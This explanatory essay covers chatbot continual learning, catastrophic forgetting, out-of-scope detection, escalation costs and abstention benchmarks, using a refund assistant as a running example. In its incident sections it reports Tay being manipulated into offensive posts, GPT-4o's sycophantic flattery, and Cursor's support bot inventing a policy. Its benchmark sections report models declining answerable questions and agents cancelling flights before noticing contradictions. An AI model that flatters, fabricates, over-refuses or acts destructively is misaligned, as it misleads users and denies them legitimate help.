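1. The shop logs each conversation together with the tool calls and the outcome, such as whether the customer had to write again.
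2. Staff filter the logs. They remove names and card numbers, and they drop conversations that would teach the wrong thing, such as a refund that later turned out to be fraudulent.
3. People rate the remaining replies and write better ones where the chatbot went wrong. Another model may do some of the rating.
4. A training program adjusts a copy of the model while the released version goes on serving customers.
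5. Staff test the copy on questions that it did not train on, including questions about subjects that the new data does not cover.
6. The shop gives the new version to perhaps 5% of customers, compares the results with the old version's, and then extends it to the rest. It keeps the old version in case it has to go back.

Live updating skips most of these steps. A customer writes something, the software turns it into a training example and adjusts the parameters at once, and the next customer talks to the altered model. A correction can therefore affect every customer within seconds, whether it is good or bad.

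The arithmetic of a single update can be the same in both cases:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target, the reply it should have given. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. The program moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss on the current example. The formula doesn't check whether the target is true or whether the step makes other answers worse.

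A toy model with one parameter shows how that second problem arises. Suppose the loss on an old task is (θ − 1)², so θ = 1 is perfect, and the loss on a new task is (θ − 3)². At θ = 1, the gradient for the new task is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.25, the update gives θ = 1 − 0.25 × (−4) = 2. The loss on the new task falls from 4 to 1, but the loss on the old task rises from 0 to 1. A language model can fit both tasks far more easily because it has billions of parameters, but its tasks still share many of them.

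Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. According to *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), it happens when a neural network learns a series of tasks and each new one changes the weights learned for earlier ones, making the network worse at them. We can measure it as the fall in accuracy on old tasks. Suppose version D answers 90 of 100 test questions about refunds correctly, and 50 of 100 about delivery. The shop retrains it on delivery conversations, and its scores become 60 for refunds and 85 for delivery. Its refund score has fallen by 30 points, a third of what it was. But its average has risen from 70 to 72.5, so a manager who looked only at the average would release the retrained version.

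Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, sort most remedies for forgetting old tasks into three groups. Developers can mix saved examples from old tasks into the new training data, which is called replay. They can add a penalty to the loss for changing parameters that mattered to old tasks. Or they can give each task its own part of the network. Replay is popular, but it takes more computation as the chatbot gains experience because there are more examples to replay.

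### A loop that the chatbot starts itself

Even if a shop solved the problem of forgetting, somebody would still have to decide what the model should learn and supply the correct answers. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues object that most research on continual learning leaves both tasks to engineers. They want fully autonomous agents to start their own learning, and they propose a framework for this called SOLA (self-initiated open-world continual learning and adaptation).

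The agent first notices something that its training did not prepare it for. It describes the new thing as well as its existing knowledge allows and chooses a response that suits the description. If the new thing matters to its job, it gets a correct answer from a user or another source and learns from it, so that the thing will not be new next time. Throughout, it weighs the risk of responding wrongly. If it can't describe the new thing, it falls back on a low-risk default. A self-driving car might slow down, and a robot that greets hotel guests might do nothing.

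The researchers also built a chatbot that goes through the whole loop. CML (Command Matching and Learning) turns typed commands into actions such as switching lights on and off. Its developers give it a few sample commands for each action, and it tries to match what the user types to one of them. In Mazumder and Liu's example, a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen", and CML finds no match. It works out which part of the command it can match and which known commands are similar. It then offers to switch the kitchen light off, switch it on, or change its colour. When the user picks the first option, CML switches off the light and adds "turn off the light in the X" to its list of commands, where X can be any room.

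CML also limits how many questions it asks so it doesn't annoy people. When it has too little information, it asks the user to rephrase the command, because a list of random options might make the user lose confidence in it.

CML learns without retraining. It saves each new command as a line of text in what is effectively a memory store, so the new command can't overwrite an old one as a parameter update can, and staff could delete it. But CML can learn only new ways to request actions that its developers have already provided, and the developers also wrote the rules for when it asks questions and what it asks.

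The loop depends on users giving correct answers. Mazumder and Liu accept that users can be mistaken and that some will lie. They propose that a chatbot put new facts in a buffer of unverified knowledge, ask other users about them, and trust a fact only after K randomly chosen users have confirmed it. This seems workable for light switches, since somebody who wants the kitchen light off has no reason to pick the wrong option. It would work badly for a refund assistant. If version D asked ten customers whether the shop gives refunds without a receipt, all ten might say yes because they would benefit. For facts like these, the chatbot would have to ask the staff.

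### Two early systems that learned from users

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk that collected its own training examples. It estimated from the conversation how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the chatbot saved the user's next message as an example of what a person would say at that point. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. The researchers periodically retrained the model on all the collected examples, which nobody inspected or cleaned.

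In the test, the chatbot had to pick a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates. A version trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people got 30.3% right. Adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. The same additions raised a version trained on 131,000 examples only from 44.7% to 46.3%, so the method helped more when ordinary training data was scarce. Adding 20,000 corrections improved the chatbot about as much as adding 60,000 saved messages for it to imitate.

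The team also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, using only those that the chatbot had rated as satisfying. Accuracy for the smaller version still fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. The chatbot had improved by imitating people, but this drop counts against the idea that a chatbot could get better simply by talking more.

The users in this study were crowdworkers paid to chat, and they had little reason to sabotage the system. Some gave poor answers anyway, and the researchers deliberately kept those. Picking a reply from a list is also a limited test, because several other candidates might have been good replies too.

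Amazon tried learning from users on a much larger scale. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that helped the voice assistant Alexa recover from misunderstandings. If Alexa heard "play maj and dragons", some customers gave up, but others tried again with "play imagine dragons". The system looked for such patterns across millions of customers and replaced the bad request with the good one before Alexa interpreted it.

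The program first cut three months of anonymised logs into sessions, starting a new one whenever a customer paused for more than 45 seconds. It counted a session as a failure if the customer broke in with a word such as "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not help, and as a success otherwise. Then it counted how often one request led to another. Let s be the original request and t a possible replacement. The program considered t an improvement if

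P(success | t) × R(s, t) > P(success | s)

where P(success | t) is the share of times that a session ended well directly after t, and R(s, t) adds up the probabilities of getting from s to t in any number of steps. Among the improvements, it chose the t with the highest value on the left. In the team's small example of customers trying to play the album *Despicable Me*, the best replacement scores 2/3 and the original request 0.

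A daily job updated the list of replacements. An automatic check compared how often customers ran into trouble with and without each replacement, and blocked those that did significantly worse. In a trial of more than two weeks, the system cut the rate of defective requests by over 30%. Three months after launch, replacements that made things significantly better outnumbered those that made them significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. People still oversaw the system. Alarms alerted the team to unusual changes, and annotators checked a sample of the traffic each week.

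The system learned without anyone labelling its training data, but it stored what it learned in a database of request pairs. Like CML's memory store, this database could be extended by software and corrected line by line by people.

The program's mistakes show the weakness of learning from behaviour. It replaced "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for *Carter IV*. The team explains that such errors can arise when a request often fails for a while and customers settle for something similar. Because the program counted anything short of an evident failure as a success, it could not tell whether customers had settled for an album or wanted it all along.

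Once in use, the replacements also affected the data for the next round of learning. If Alexa always plays *Carter IV*, the logs no longer record what would have happened with the original request. A later paper from Amazon's Alexa group, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), reports that ignoring this effect leads to false positives and false negatives over time. The group's revised method, which accounts for how well each replacement performs, reduced defects by up to 31.22% in relative terms.

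Learning after release also risks abrupt changes in a chatbot's behavior. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to frequently update the model that decides which application should handle a spoken request. The method learns from user interactions but is designed to try alternatives gradually, so that a request that worked yesterday does not suddenly stop working.

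### Newer ways to change the parameters

Researchers have recently gone back to the harder problem of storing new knowledge in the model itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write text that it then trains on. The model lists a passage's implications, which the researchers call a self-edit, and a training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list. The researchers then question the updated model about the passage without showing it the text. If a self-edit leads to better answers, they train the model to write similar ones.

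Before this training, a model with about 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and using implications from GPT-4.1, a larger model, instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of practice at writing self-edits, the model scored 47.0% with its own implications.

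So a model can learn to prepare its own study material, but this one still depended heavily on people. Every passage came with questions and reference answers, which the researchers needed to tell good self-edits from bad ones. A shop's new policy page doesn't come with these. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it meant fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model. When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model one passage after another, without any special effort to prevent forgetting, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined.

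The researchers also chose passages that the model could already understand when given the text. A shop could therefore give a chatbot similar knowledge by letting it look up the page, which staff could correct later. Changing the parameters makes more sense when there is too much material to look up, or when the chatbot needs a skill and not just a fact.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any computer code, including code that rewrites the software around the model, but that both this study and the earlier one let the model choose only the training data and some settings. People chose the rule that turns those choices into new parameters.

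Researchers have also tried to reduce forgetting by changing fewer parameters. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. These slots hold trainable parameters rather than readable notes, and the model uses only a tiny share of them for each piece of text.

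Updating every slot that a new fact touched still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The team therefore gave each slot a score for how specific it was to the new material:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

In this formula, c(i) is how often the new material uses slot i, and the sum covers all slots. N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b(i) is how many of them use slot i. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is 0, so the slot scores 0 however often the new material uses it. If 99 use it, the logarithm is about 2.3, and if none do, it is about 6.9. The team then updated only the highest-scoring slots, using 500 when teaching single facts.

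The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured how far its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell. Updating all the parameters cut the score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains small add-ons to the model, cut it by 71%. The sparse method cut it by 11% and learned the new facts at least as well. These percentages are relative to the starting score, so an 89% cut would take a score of 50 down to 5.5.

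*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) applied the idea to pretrained language models by adding memory layers to them. With these layers, the models again learned quickly and forgot little, whereas updating all the parameters taught them little and made them much worse at school mathematics problems.

In 2025, Google researchers proposed a broader redesign called nested learning. They treat a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each updating at its own pace. Some parts change with nearly every input, while others change rarely and so protect older knowledge.

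These results suggest that forgetting is more an engineering problem than a permanent barrier, although the sparse method's main test used a small model and a thousand trivia facts. A model that forgets very little will also retain falsehoods, and the scoring formula does not distinguish a lie about the refund policy from a correction.

### What today's assistants keep

The leading assistants mostly learn about their users through memory stores. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in 2024 and, in April 2025, let it also draw on past conversations. Anthropic and Google added similar features to Claude and Gemini. When a user mentions a nut allergy in March and gets a recipe without nuts in June, the software has most likely added a saved note or an old conversation to the model's input. Users can usually delete these notes or turn the feature off.

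None of the three companies has publicly described a general-purpose assistant whose parameters change while people talk to it. When Lin and colleagues introduced their method in October 2025, they described language models as typically static after deployment. Developers do release new versions, which they may train on past conversations, depending on users' settings. The company starts this retraining and can test the new version before releasing it.

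Companies have practical reasons not to update a chatbot's model during conversations. Millions of people share one model, so a live update from one conversation could change everyone else's answers and might reveal something private. Giving each user a separate set of parameters would avoid that, but it would cost more and leave the company with millions of slightly different models to test. Notes in a memory store provide much of the same personalisation, and users can read them.

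### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day. The company had designed it to learn from the people it talked to. Groups of users fed it abuse, and it began to post racist and other offensive messages. Some of these messages only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system.

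Microsoft never published a full technical account of Tay, so outsiders can't tell how much of its abuse came from changed parameters, stored phrases or simple repetition. In any case, nobody reviewed what users had taught Tay before it posted what it learned. Hancock and colleagues also didn't review what their chatbot learned from users, and they got good results, but their users were paid to chat and the model changed only when the researchers retrained it.

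OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a failure of retraining, although people sometimes mention it alongside Tay. OpenAI's staff trained a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, tested it and finished releasing it on 25 April. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and went back to an earlier version.

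OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's results had looked good in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the model.

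OpenAI therefore had most of the safeguards that Tay lacked, but it still released a model that had learned to flatter its customers. Part of the reason may be that neither the reward nor the trial treated flattery as a fault. People tend to approve of flattery, so a model that has learned to flatter will also do well in a trial that measures approval. The old version did work as a safeguard, because OpenAI could restore it. A system that updates itself live has no old version to restore unless somebody saves copies along the way and can tell which was the last good one.

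### What later learning does to earlier tests

According to the OECD, assurances about a system's performance and safety apply to the version that people tested, and later adaptation can invalidate them. To give the same assurances for a system that keeps learning, a developer would have to vouch for every future version, whatever data it learns from. The OECD calls this considerably harder than assuring a static system. It suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, for example to prevent a system that started out fair from becoming biased. The EU AI Act's special provisions for systems that continue to learn address the same concern.

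For version D, this means that a test result holds only until the model is next updated. Suppose the shop tests the assistant in January and finds that it wrongly refunds 1 claim in 200. If the shop retrains it in February, the January figure describes a model that is no longer in use. The shop can rerun the tests before each release, which is manageable once a month. With live updates, it would have to test after every conversation or accept not knowing the current error rate.

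Automated tests reduce the problem only for mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Alexa's automatic check could block a replacement that led to more interruptions and abandoned requests, but it could miss one that customers put up with.

The OECD writes mainly about models that continue to change, but its argument applies to memory stores too. If version D can save notes about customers and act on them, a test with an empty store doesn't cover its behaviour after six months of notes, even if the model itself is frozen. Even version C changes in a sense when staff rewrite the policy page, but a person has chosen that change and can read it.

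### Is learning necessary for autonomy, or sufficient?

Liu, Mazumder and colleagues make the best case that an autonomous chatbot has to keep learning after release. No training set covers everything a chatbot will encounter. If a chatbot can't learn, engineers have to step in whenever the world changes, and a system that constantly needs engineers is not fully autonomous.

The argument is correct but limited. Version C can handle a missing box without a clerk's help, even though it retains nothing for the next customer with a missing box. A chatbot does not need to keep learning after release to handle a single refund, or a day's worth of refunds.

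The case for learning is stronger over a longer period. Suppose the shop starts accepting a new kind of gift card, which version C's tools can refund but its instructions don't cover. Version C might hand every such claim to a person, even after hundreds of them. A chatbot that could learn from the clerk's first few decisions would soon need less help. Staff could achieve the same by adding a paragraph to the knowledge base, but then they would be doing the learning for it. How much a chatbot needs to learn depends on how long people expect to leave it alone and how quickly its surroundings change.

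Learning alone does not make a chatbot autonomous. Alexa's system of replacements improved itself every day with little human help, but it only reworded requests that customers had already made. If the shop gave version B a memory store, it would learn customers' preferences but still be unable to issue refunds. By most definitions, version C acts more autonomously than either, although it learns nothing.

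Learning makes a chatbot more independent only to the extent that the chatbot decides what to learn, finds the answers and applies them without anybody's approval. In Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote its own training text, but people chose the passages, the questions and the method of updating. CML starts its own lessons and applies them immediately, but only within a list of actions that its developers wrote.

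The shop can decide whether the chatbot keeps learning separately from whether it acts without approval. It could let version D retrain itself every night while a clerk approves each refund, which gives the clerk a chance to catch a bad lesson before it costs money. Or it could freeze the model and let it pay refunds on its own, relying on last month's tests as long as the policy, the tools and the customers stay much the same. If the shop allowed both at once, the chatbot could learn a false lesson from Monday's customers and pay out refunds based on it on Tuesday morning, before anyone had seen the mistake.

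## How does a chatbot recognise a request it was not prepared for?

The learning loop that Mazumder and Liu propose begins when a chatbot detects something its training did not prepare it for. A chatbot that never learns also needs to detect such cases. Version C of the refund assistant will pay strange claims as well as routine ones if it can't tell them apart.

Engineers call the general problem anomaly detection: finding cases that differ from what a system normally handles. In conversation, the clearest case is an out-of-scope request, which falls outside the tasks or situations the shop built and tested the chatbot for. For example, a customer might ask the refund assistant whether a lamp is safe to use in a bathroom. The message itself usually contains the evidence that a request is out of scope.

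A familiar request can also arrive in unusual circumstances. "My lamp arrived cracked" is an ordinary message, but the order records may show that the same customer has reported damage on five of their last six orders, which the wording alone would not reveal. If 2% of orders arrive damaged at random, the chance of exactly five in six is 6 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98, or about 2 in 100 million. Either fraud or a careless courier on that customer's street could explain the pattern.

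Gradual change is harder to see because every message looks normal. Suppose questions about gift cards usually make up 1% of 10,000 conversations a day, or about 100, and vary by 10 or so by chance. A sudden jump to 160 would stand out. If the number rose slowly from 100 to 160 over three months, no day would stand out from the days just before it, and staff would find the change only by comparing this month with a much earlier one.

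### Four ways to detect an out-of-scope request

The simplest method uses the intent classifier that many support bots already have. For a message x, the classifier gives each known intent i a probability P(i | x), and the software compares the highest one with a threshold τ:

flag x if max P(i | x) < τ

The classifier might give "my lamp came cracked" a 0.94 probability of meaning "damaged item". With a threshold of τ = 0.7, the chatbot goes ahead. For the bathroom question, the highest probability might be 0.41, for "delivery", so the software flags it.

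This method fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. The classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among the intents on its list, even if none of them fits. "How do I return this lamp to its factory settings?" shares most of its words with a request to return a product, and might score 0.95 for that intent. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adds a fine-tuned language model that makes the final decision, but only on messages about which the classifier is uncertain. This saves computation, but the factory-settings question would still be treated as a return request.

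Measuring distance avoids the forced choice between known intents. The software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. It flags a new message if even the nearest stored example is too far away:

flag x if min d(x, xₖ) > r

Here d is the distance, xₖ is each stored example in turn, and r is the largest distance the developers allow. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) matches messages to their nearest known examples and uses no out-of-scope messages in training, so developers don't have to imagine what customers might ask. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) learns boundaries around clusters of known requests instead of measuring from single examples. The choice of embedding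 matters as much as the boundary. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines a general-purpose embedding with one adapted to the chatbot's subject, and reports gains of 8–20% over recent methods on a score that counts both misses and false alarms.

Distance from known requests is a poor guide when a new request resembles a known one but differs in an important detail, such as a refund to somebody else's card. It also causes false alarms when customers word ordinary requests oddly.

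A chatbot that writes its own replies may have no list of intents to compare a request with. Developers can instead have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. The software flags the question when the share of answers with the most common meaning falls below a set threshold. Suppose the model answers a question about a shop's return period ten times, giving 30 days six times, 14 days three times and 60 days once. Agreement is 60%, so with a threshold of 80% the chatbot would withhold its answer. This method takes ten times the computation of a single answer, and the software must also decide which answers mean the same thing. It can also miss errors that the model makes every time. If most shops allow 30 days but this one allows 21, all ten answers may well be 30 days.

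Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or offering it "I don't know" as an answer, takes much less computation, but the model's estimate may be wrong too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated uncertainty performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question, although other researchers have improved it through fine-tuning.

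As described here, all four methods examine one message at a time. To detect the customer with five damage claims, the software must check the order history or give it to the model. It must also count gift-card questions to detect the rise in them.

### The CLINC150 study

Most early test collections for intent classifiers contained only messages that matched an intent on the list, so they could not be used to measure how well a chatbot detected messages that matched none. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built one that could, now called CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Crowdworkers wrote 22,500 messages for 150 intents in ten subjects, such as banking and travel. The collection also has 1,200 out-of-scope messages in the same short, casual style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". These were hard to collect, because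 only about 69% of the messages that workers wrote when prompted for them fell outside all 150 intents.

The team tried a probability threshold, a 151st intent for all out-of-scope messages, and a separate first stage that only decides whether a message is in scope. The table gives the results for BERT, an early language model and their most accurate classifier on in-scope messages.

| Method with BERT | In-scope messages given the right intent | Out-of-scope messages caught |
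|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra intent, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra intent, 250 out-of-scope training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate first stage, fewer in-scope training examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

A classifier could thus be almost perfect on the requests it was trained to handle and still miss about half of the out-of-scope ones. The best catch rate in the study was 66%, from the chatbot platform Rasa with 250 out-of-scope training examples. Rasa caught none when it used a threshold instead and had uneven amounts of training data for different intents.

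Newer methods have improved on these 2019 classifiers. Larson and colleagues focused on missed out-of-scope messages and treated false alarms as a lesser problem, because a customer who gets a fallback reply can try again. But a shop that sends every flagged message to a clerk has to pay for each false alarm. Out-of-scope messages made up 18% of the test messages (1,000 of 5,500), and they may be much rarer in a live service.

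### How many flags are real?

Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 2% are out of scope. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. So it catches 180 of the 200 out-of-scope conversations and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 ordinary ones, which is 490. The clerk receives 670 flagged conversations, and only 180 of them, or 27%, are real:

P(out of scope | flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

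The detector wrongly flags only a small share of ordinary conversations, but these outnumber out-of-scope conversations so heavily that most of its flags are false alarms.

The shop can't reduce both kinds of error by moving the threshold. The next table adds two invented settings and assumes that a clerk spends three minutes on each flag.

| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total flags | Staff time a day |
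|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags little (catches 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 140 | 60 | 98 | 238 | 12 hours |
| Original (90% and 5%) | 180 | 20 | 490 | 670 | 33.5 hours |
| Flags a lot (97% and 15%) | 194 | 6 | 1,470 | 1,664 | 83 hours |

Going from the first setting to the second takes about 32 minutes of staff time for each extra case caught, and going from the second to the third takes about three and a half hours. If a clerk's time costs $30 an hour, that is roughly $16 and $107 per extra case. If a missed case typically costs the shop $40, only the first change is worth making.

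The result also depends on the share of conversations that are out of scope. If that share rises from 2% to 4% and the detector stays the same, it will raise 840 flags, of which 360, or 43%, are real. A manager who tracks only the percentage of flags that are real will think the detector has improved, although it now misses 40 cases a day instead of 20. Staff can find the missed cases only by reading some conversations that the detector didn't flag.

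For the same reason, detectors from different services are hard to compare. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports that its banking chatbot caught more than 90% of the cases that needed a handoff, and that more than 90% of its handoffs were correct. Reaching both figures is much easier when many customers need a person, as when they are reporting fraud, than when only 2% do.

A shop can also derive the threshold from the costs of a single decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, let c_ℓ be the labour cost of handing a decision to a person and c_w the cost of a wrong action. If p̂ is the chatbot's estimated chance of being right, acting costs (1 − p̂) × c_w on average. Escalation is cheaper when

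p̂ < τ*, where τ* = 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

If a clerk's check costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $40, the chatbot should escalate whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 95%. For a wrong tracking link that costs the shop $4, the threshold falls to 50%. The rule assumes that clerks are always right, which overstates their accuracy.

The chatbot also needs an accurate p̂, its estimate of its chance of being right. If p̂ is 10 percentage points too high, the chatbot will pay a $40 refund when its actual chance of being right is 86%. The expected loss is then $5.60, when a check would have cost $2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found such errors to be common when they had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, and the estimate was too high in 66%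 of the combinations of model and condition. The models also differed widely in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when its accuracy was 91%.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning another model on worked examples of the calculation brought the share to almost 100%, but the prompts in that test included an accuracy figure for each prediction. Without that figure, the model made up its own and got about 84% of the decisions right. A shop would seldom have such a figure for an unfamiliar claim.

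### Do language models hold back when they should?

Many chatbots have no separate detector, and their designers rely on the language model itself to hold back from answering, which researchers call abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise, or depended on recent events or personal opinion. Others left out necessary details or were unclear about what the person wanted. The team made some of the questions by deleting essential information from ordinary maths and science problems.

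In AbstentionBench, models abstained on almost all of one set of questions about famous unknowns, but on almost none of a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, often because they invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain. A prompt describing when to abstain improved results in AbstentionBench, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

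Those models are now old, and some of the newest have the opposite fault. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests financial knowledge with multiple-choice questions. On questions about January to September 2026, much of which probably came after the models' training data ended, GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time when it had that option. It was right on 98.4% of the few questions it answered. When it had to choose an answer, it got 53.8% right, so even allowing for lucky guesses, it had abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 63.7% and was right on barely half of the rest.

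*EarthRecord* (2026), a test with satellite images, suggests that a model can decline questions it lacks the evidence to answer without also declining many answerable ones. GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient, but it also declined in 38.8% of runs on answerable recognition questions, usually without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 declined in 35 of the 36 runs and in only 4.2% of the recognition runs. Of the 25 recognition questions that Astra declined on every attempt, Opus 5.5 answered 12 correctly every time.

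Version C has to hold back from actions as well as answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other changes a single thing, such as an instruction, a record or a tool, so that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. Many pairs resemble the cracked lamp claim with a suspicious order history, because the request stays the same and only the circumstances differ.

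The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models did 80.6% of the jobs they should have done but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have. They were no more reliable at holding back when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Several models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the evidence in a tool result. A better detector would not have prevented many of these failures unless it also stopped the action. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

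Models also differ in whether they ask for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each detail by asking a precise question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the details and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%.

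To keep agents from asking about everything, the team scored them on both precision, the share of questions that were relevant, and recall, the share of missing details they obtained:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five missing details by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives it a combined score of 14.5%. Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks, the best result. A smaller model trained with a reward based on this score asked better questions and did better work, including in the subject it had not trained on, so models seem able to learn when to ask.

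Newer models are not always better at judging when to ask for clarification. In one test in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a partner's instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 22% of the turns where an earlier AI worker had picked the wrong piece and in 11% of the comparison turns. GPT-5.5 asked in about 3% of the turns in both groups.

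The closest test to the refund assistant's work comes from the phone-software company Dialpad. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, derived 500 simulated conversations from real support transcripts. An agent could pass by solving the problem, transferring the customer when appropriate, or correctly treating the request as out of scope. GPT-5.4, the best of 17 models, passed 45.0% on average across five AI judges, whose individual figures ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%. It passed 90.6% of the automatic checks, which covered whether it had used the required tools and finished the conversation, but not whether a transfer was appropriate. The overall pass rate doesn't isolate escalation, so a shop would still need to measure that separately.

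### After detection

Once the chatbot detects something unusual, it can refuse, ask, escalate or continue. Refusing makes sense for the bathroom question if nobody at the shop can answer it either. If the customer has ordered two lamps, the chatbot should ask which one is cracked. The five damage claims should go to a clerk, who can examine photos and has the authority to decide. If a request for a tracking link is oddly worded, the chatbot can continue, because a wrong guess does little harm.

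How a chatbot should respond depends partly on where its uncertainty comes from. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates uncertainty due to the question from uncertainty due to gaps in a particular model's knowledge. A customer can clear up a vague question, but if the chatbot doesn't know the shop's policy, it needs to look up a document or contact a member of staff.

Developers can also use fixed rules, rather than the model, to make the final decision about handing a conversation to a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that works this way. Signals from the conversation can prompt the agent to consider a handoff, but the rules are applied to a running record of the conversation, including earlier requests for clarification or for a person, so one angry word need not trigger a transfer.

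Detection reduces harm only if the response is sound. In the base-rate example, let q be the share of the 180 caught cases that the chatbot or the staff then handle badly. The number of out-of-scope cases that go wrong each day is

20 + 180q

If q is 0, only the 20 missed cases go wrong. If q is 0.5, 110 cases go wrong, and if it is 1, all 200 do and the detector makes no difference. How well clerks handle flagged cases therefore matters as much as the detector's catch rate.

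In April 2025, an AI support bot at Anysphere responded badly to users of its coding assistant, Cursor, who were being logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who contacted support got an email from "Sam", who described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new policy. According to eWeek, the email gave the rule as "one device per subscription". Sam was the bot, and no such policy existed. Cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged the incorrect response on Reddit, apologised, and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. The evidence for commercial damage is weaker, because both Goldman and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describe the subscription cancellations only as reported.

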